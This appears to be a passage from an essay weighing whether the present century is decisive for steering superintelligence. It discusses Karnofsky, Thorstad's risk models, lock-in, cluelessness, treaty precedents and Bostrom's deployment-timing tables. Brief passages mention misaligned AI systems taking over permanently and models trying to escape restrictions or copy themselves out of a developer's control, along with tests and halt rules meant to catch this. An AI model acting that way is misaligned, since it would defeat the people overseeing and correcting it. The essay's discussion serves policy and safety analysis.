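Shlegeris agrees that influence is still rising, and expects the year someone builds the first superintelligence to matter more than 2020 did. But he doubts the rise can last. If the risk of extinction stays as high as it is now, humanity won't have a very long future, and if the risk falls close to zero, later people will have much less to prevent.

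### Karnofsky's most important century

In *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could set off explosive growth in productivity before 2100, soon giving people, or machines, the technology to settle the galaxy. Whoever directs the settlement might be able to lock in the new societies' values for billions of years. If so, events this century could decide what happens across much of the galaxy.

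Karnofsky says the strangeness of this conclusion kept him skeptical for years. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he argues that the alternatives are strange too. Someone more conservative might think that settling the galaxy will take 500 years, or even 100,000. On a chart of the galaxy's whole history, that delay would be less than one pixel wide. People alive now would still be among the earliest members of a galactic civilization.

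Karnofsky puts the chance that humanity never settles the galaxy at more than 50%, because space travel may be too hard, people may not want to go, or they may destroy themselves first, among other possibilities. But to be nearly certain that settlement will never happen, someone would need to be remarkably confident about the limits of technology or about what people will choose over thousands of years. Karnofsky would find the present ordinary if the galaxy were already full of life, or if space travel and computers had never looked possible, but neither is true.

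This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the hypothesis just because it sounds too grand, but it does much less to show that this century in particular is the decisive one. Karnofsky concedes that the conservative view lacks the same urgency for people alive today. A delay of 100,000 years hardly shows on a timeline of the galaxy, but it covers 1,000 centuries. If each were equally likely to be the decisive one, this century would have a 0.1% chance, which a Bayes factor of 100 would raise to 9%. To justify a much higher probability, Karnofsky needs evidence that the technology is coming soon.

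### What does an arrival date add?

Forecasts of superintelligence can supply some of that evidence. But an arrival this century would make the present unusually influential only if it were decisive and people could steer it. Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century. If it does, there is a 30% chance that its arrival settles the long-run future, and if it would settle that future, there is a 30% chance that people can knowingly improve the result. The chance of all three is

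80% × 30% × 30% = 7%.

Certainty that superintelligence will arrive this century would raise the estimate only to 9%, while doubling the chance that people can steer it would raise the estimate to 14%. Showing that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 rather than 2060 would change the estimate only because the earlier date leaves less time to prepare.

MacAskill has since moved a long way toward the view he criticized. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years and a very fast intelligence explosion soon after. In his informal comparison, people who reason in detail about causes had done better on COVID-19, solar power and AI progress than people who extend broad historical trends. He also argued that the next five to ten years are special, because investment in AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy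 to a large one only once.

The better track record is relevant to his earlier worry that people who think they live at the hinge of history have probably reasoned badly. But it is an informal record of fairly short-range predictions, and he acknowledges that superforecasters don't share many of his current views. His argument about investment is about speed, and it gives no reason to think that the results will be permanent or that anyone can steer them.

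### Does a duty require a record?

The hinge of history hypothesis mainly supports the fourth of the five premises behind the duty to steer, that later people will be worse placed to act. But the hypothesis is a much stronger claim than the duty needs. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American and Soviet leaders had a duty to avoid nuclear war. They didn't first have to establish that 1962 was the most influential year in history, or that nobody in 2062 would have more power than they did.

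MacAskill thought similar doubts applied to the weaker suggestion that the present might be enormously influential without being the most influential time. A century is ten times as likely to be among the ten most influential as to be the most influential, but if there are a million centuries, that chance is still only one in 100,000. However, a duty to act doesn't depend on a century's rank, because any number of centuries could be influential enough to give the people living in them such a duty. If people now could reduce by one percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion, they would save 80 million lives on average, whether this century ranked first or 400th.

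His 2019 post supports this. He thought it plausible that longtermists should put significant resources into reducing near-term risks even if the chance of living at the hinge of history were only 0.1%, because so much would be at stake.

He also argued that if some later time will be more influential, altruists should save their resources for it. That may be good advice for a foundation with money to invest, but it is much less useful to a government deciding whether to sign a treaty this year or a company deciding whether to train its next model, because neither can leave the decision to someone in 2200.

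## Would acting now achieve more than waiting?

Arguments for steering superintelligence now often count the people who would never live if humanity died out, but those people will live only if humanity also survives every later danger. David Thorstad finds in *High risk, low reward* that, for this reason, believing the world is very dangerous usually weakens the longtermist case for making it safer.

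### The value of one safer century

In Thorstad's simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks as they were. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. If they survive, they gain this century's value plus the expected value of all the centuries after it:

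*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*.

The benefit of acting is therefore

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk per century is. A higher risk leaves more to prevent, but it also means that humanity probably won't last long afterward. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. Even removing this century's risk entirely would gain only one century's value.

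Longtermists can reply that later centuries will be better than this one. Thorstad considers a case where the tenth century from now is 100 times as valuable as the present one, the twentieth 400 times, and so on. Cutting the risk by 10% then gains about 50,000 times the value of the present century if the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 times if it is 20%.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. This is the time of perils hypothesis, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made popular. If risk falls to a low level, *s*, after this century, surviving it is worth *v*/*s*, and the benefit becomes

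*f* × *r* × *v*/*s*.

With *f* = 0.1, *r* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.0001, the benefit is 200 centuries of value instead of 0.1. The table shows, in centuries of value, how the benefit of the same 10% cut depends on how long the danger lasts.

| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
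| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a great deal on surviving. The second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall by anything close to 2,000-fold, from 20% to 0.01%. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but he thinks they give little detail about how. If all countries acted as one, for instance, they would care about everyone's survival and not just their own citizens'. But several countries contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would multiply what those countries have at stake by 20 at most.

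Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, much as some have cleaned up their air. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils. But he objects that in Aschenbrenner's model, risk comes from consumption, while most pessimists blame new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes.

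Thorstad's model is a good argument against the claim that reducing risk is worth trillions of lives, but a much weaker one against the claim that it is worthwhile at all. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% would still save, on average, 160 million of the people now alive. Thorstad accepts that such work could be quite valuable.

### Could superintelligence make later centuries safe?

Thorstad postpones discussing the reply that AI could end the time of perils. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war and protect people from new bioweapons. If it arrived by 2050, the dangerous period might last less than a century, as in the table's first column.

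The risk would also have to stay low. At one in 10,000 per century, humanity would last a million years on average, so whatever kept people safe would have to last far longer than any government has. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI would make this possible. They call a feature of the future locked in once its range of plausible outcomes has become much smaller. Examples include extinction and a world government that nobody can ever change.

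Human institutions drift from their founders' values because people die and their successors want different things. An institution run by AI could store its founders' values digitally, with error correction and copies in many places. When it faced a hard decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask what to do. It could also have many systems judge independently and follow the majority. If each of three systems had an independent 1% chance of drifting from the original values, the chance that at least two would drift would be about 0.03%.

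Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. They argue that this is feasible, but say much less about whether anyone would want it.

The argument depends on engineering that nobody has done. Copies of one AI system may well share a flaw, in which case a majority vote among them would repeat the mistake. The institution would also have to be aligned with its founders' values, which is the problem that worries people about superintelligence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that if alignment fails, AI systems with other goals may take over permanently, which would also be lock-in. Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" argument relies on lock-in, but he admits in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of it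 was "pretty hand-wavy".

Lock-in is therefore a plausible but unproven way for present choices to have very long effects. It also makes early action more dangerous, because research that helps developers give an AI system lasting goals would help a dictator as much as a democracy. If people could later undo what the first superintelligence did, there would be less need to get everything right now, but they could also undo any good the present generation had achieved.

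### Can anyone tell what steering would do?

Even lasting effects give no reason to act unless people can tell which effects will be good. Hilary Greaves (2016), in "Cluelessness", distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about this. Helping someone across the road changes when other people meet and have children, so it could lead to the birth of a tyrant centuries later. But not helping could do the same, and because there is no reason to think either choice is more likely to do so, the possibilities cancel out. Other cases are harder because there are specific reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

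Slowing AI development looks like one of the harder cases. A pause could give researchers time to make systems safer. But Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong, and several are easy to imagine:

- Development moves to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programs.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so progress afterward is more sudden.
- Governments build a powerful system of surveillance to enforce the pause and then keep it.
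- The pause comes too early, nothing bad happens, and people refuse to pause again when it would help.

Suppose a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points if it went well and raise it by five if it went badly. If we know only that the chance of it going well is between 40% and 70%, the average effect could be anywhere from one point more risk to two points less. Mogensen (2021), in "Maximal Cluelessness", considers a rule under which an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. Under that rule, both pausing and not pausing would be permissible here.

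This is a serious problem for confident claims about a pause's effects over thousands of years, but some effects are easier to predict. For example, testing models for attempts to escape their restrictions has fairly predictable benefits within a few years. Several of the dangers Bostrom describes also depend on how governments design a pause, so better design could narrow the range of plausible effects.

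Christian Tarsney considers a related problem in "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism" (2023). He supposes that an action puts the world in a better state, but that in every later year some unrelated event might wipe out the difference. For example, people might save civilization from one disaster, and another might later destroy it. If the yearly chance of such an event is *q* and the benefit is the same every year until then, the expected total is about 1/*q* years of benefit. A 1% chance gives 100 years, and a 0.01% chance gives 10,000.

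Tarsney also considers a future in which civilization spreads through space in every direction, so that its value grows with the cube of time. Halving *q* then makes the total 16 times as large. He concludes that longtermism does well for someone who simply maximizes expected value, but that on some views of the world most of that value comes from tiny chances of enormous benefits. Many people would reasonably refuse to base a treaty on such small chances.

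### Have people held back a technology before?

In its 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. The bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). Nine years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They went on testing underground, and France and China, which hadn't signed, tested in the open air. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but didn't stop countries from building better bombs.

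Biologists acted faster. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. Their field was small, few companies were involved, and the pause covered only some experiments, which soon resumed under rules.

Governments had more success with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists published the warning in 1974, and countries agreed to cut production under the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It helped that manufacturers could sell substitutes. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) similarly wants people to build other kinds of AI instead of AGI and superintelligence. But customers hardly cared which gas was in their refrigerators, while a company that gives up general AI for narrower tools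 may lose a great deal.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the most worrying precedent. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons program, because the treaty included no inspections. Large AI data centers use a lot of power and are hard to hide, so inspectors might find them more easily than a germ laboratory. But inspectors couldn't detect better algorithms this way, and a country that improved its algorithms enough would need fewer chips.

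These cases show that people can limit a technology even when powerful countries want it, but not how often such efforts succeed, since people tend to remember the ones that did. None involved a technology that companies expected to be worth trillions of dollars. The two main successes among governments also took nine and 13 years, which would be soon enough if superintelligence arrived in 2050 but not if it arrived in 2028.

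### Should donors save their money for later?

The economist Philip Trammell has argued that patient donors can often do more good by investing than by giving now. Most investors want their money soon, so those willing to wait can earn good returns. At 5% a year after inflation, a fund grows 1.6-fold in ten years and about 130-fold in a century. Its managers would also know more by then about which projects work.

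Saving is much less attractive if the money is for steering superintelligence, because it may come too late. Suppose a donor plans to wait ten years, and the money will be useless for this purpose if superintelligence arrives first. If there is a 50% chance of that, each dollar saved is worth

1.63 × 50% = 0.81 dollars

on average, so the donor should spend now. If the chance is 20%, the dollar is worth 1.30, and saving wins. The two options are equal when the chance is about 39%.

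The calculation assumes that a dollar buys as much progress in 2036 as in 2026. A dollar could buy less in 2036 if early research trains the people who do later research, or if many more donors are funding the work by then. It could buy more if researchers can by then study systems closer to superintelligence. A donor could also spend part of the money now and invest the rest.

### What does delay cost people alive now?

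Bostrom's paper examines when to develop superintelligence from the point of view of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares developing it to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, if it goes well, would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a chance *x* of killing everyone, the launch still raises average life expectancy as long as

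(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97%. If the medical gains added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would take a 97% chance of death for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom acknowledges that most people would refuse even a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so his later models give less weight to each additional year.

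Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die in that year, and four-fifths of them, or about 2% of everyone, would have survived a launch. These effects nearly cancel, and in his basic model the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is more than nine years.

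The answer is very different for someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives. Ordinary deaths don't threaten that, so the only drawback of waiting is the added risk of some other catastrophe. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares that risk with the risk of launching. As an invented example, suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilization each year, and the risk from superintelligence starts at 10% and falls each year by a twentieth of its current level. Waiting is then better until the risk from superintelligence is about 2%, which takes just over 30 years. In Bostrom's basic model, with the same starting risk and rate of decline, it is best to launch immediately.

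Bostrom had given a much stronger longtermist answer in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He calculated that every second of delay in settling space costs an enormous number of possible lives. This sounds like an argument for haste, but a successful civilization could last for billions of years. If it lasted one billion, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth

1% × 1 billion years = 10 million years

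of delay. He concluded that someone who counts all future lives equally should put safety far ahead of speed.

In Thorstad's model, if every century carries a 20% risk, surviving this one is worth five centuries on average, and raising the chance of surviving it by one percentage point is worth five years. So whether longtermists should accept five years of delay or 10 million depends on whether later centuries will be safe.

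The mathematician Olle Häggström is one of the harshest critics of the 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads it as an argument for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. In a discussion of the paper, a critic expected people to quote it as a general case for acceleration, although it leaves out most moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he considers the interests of existing people only one part of a fuller view.

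That is a fair defense of the paper as philosophy, and the deaths it counts are real. But its figures are a poor guide to policy, because they depend heavily on cures that superintelligence might not deliver and on rates of safety progress that nobody has measured.

### How the best policy changes with the date

Bostrom's paper also considers different dates for AGI. It assumes that safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until AGI exists, progresses much faster for the next 16 months because researchers can study the actual system, and then slows again. The table gives the best length of pause between building AGI and deploying it widely.

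| Risk if deployed today | AGI available now | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 4 months | None |
| 20% | 16 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 16 months | 16 months | 11 months |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 16 months |

A median of 2028 falls between the first two columns, and a median of 2050 falls slightly beyond the last. The pause gets shorter as the date gets later, because 20 years of research would already have cut a 20% risk to about 7%. That reduction depends entirely on people doing the research in the meantime, so a later date is not a reason to postpone it.

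When Bostrom lets the decision-maker also change the date of AGI, the best plan in the model is often to speed it up. If AGI is 20 years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to build it at once and deploy it 16 months later. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on a burst of safety progress once AGI exists, and on developers pausing before they deploy it, which a company whose rivals are a month behind might not do.

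If the median forecast is 2028, governments and companies have little time to create anything new. They would mostly have to use existing laws and agencies, agree on who can order a halt, and protect the most capable models from theft. Donors would have little reason to save. A leading developer could also use its lead to pause before deployment. Bostrom thinks this kind of pause is less dangerous than a government ban because it ends when a competitor catches up, but current leads are only a few months.

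If the median forecast for superintelligence were 2050, there would be time to train more researchers, test methods of inspection and negotiate a treaty. Stopping all AI development today would be harder to justify, since people might lose decades of benefits and tire of the pause before it mattered. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord suggests that gradual progress would make agreement between the United States and China easier, because people could see the danger in existing systems instead of extrapolating. A late date doesn't guarantee gradual progress, since a sudden jump could still follow years of slow progress.

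A median estimate of 2030 or 2050 for superintelligence doesn't rule out the other date. Suppose an emergency plan would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by one percentage point, but only if superintelligence arrives before 2030. Someone with a median of 2030 gives that a 50% chance, and would expect the plan to save 40 million lives on average. Someone with a median of 2050 might give it a 5% chance, and would still expect the plan to save four million.

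Safety research, inspection of large data centers, protection against theft and prompt reporting of AI incidents make sense under both medians. So do tests whose consequences developers and governments agree on in advance, such as a halt if a model tries to copy itself out of the company's control. Bostrom's model of safety testing supports this approach. When the risk is uncertain, a rule that allows early deployment after good results and requires delay after bad ones does better than any fixed deployment date, provided the people in charge follow it.
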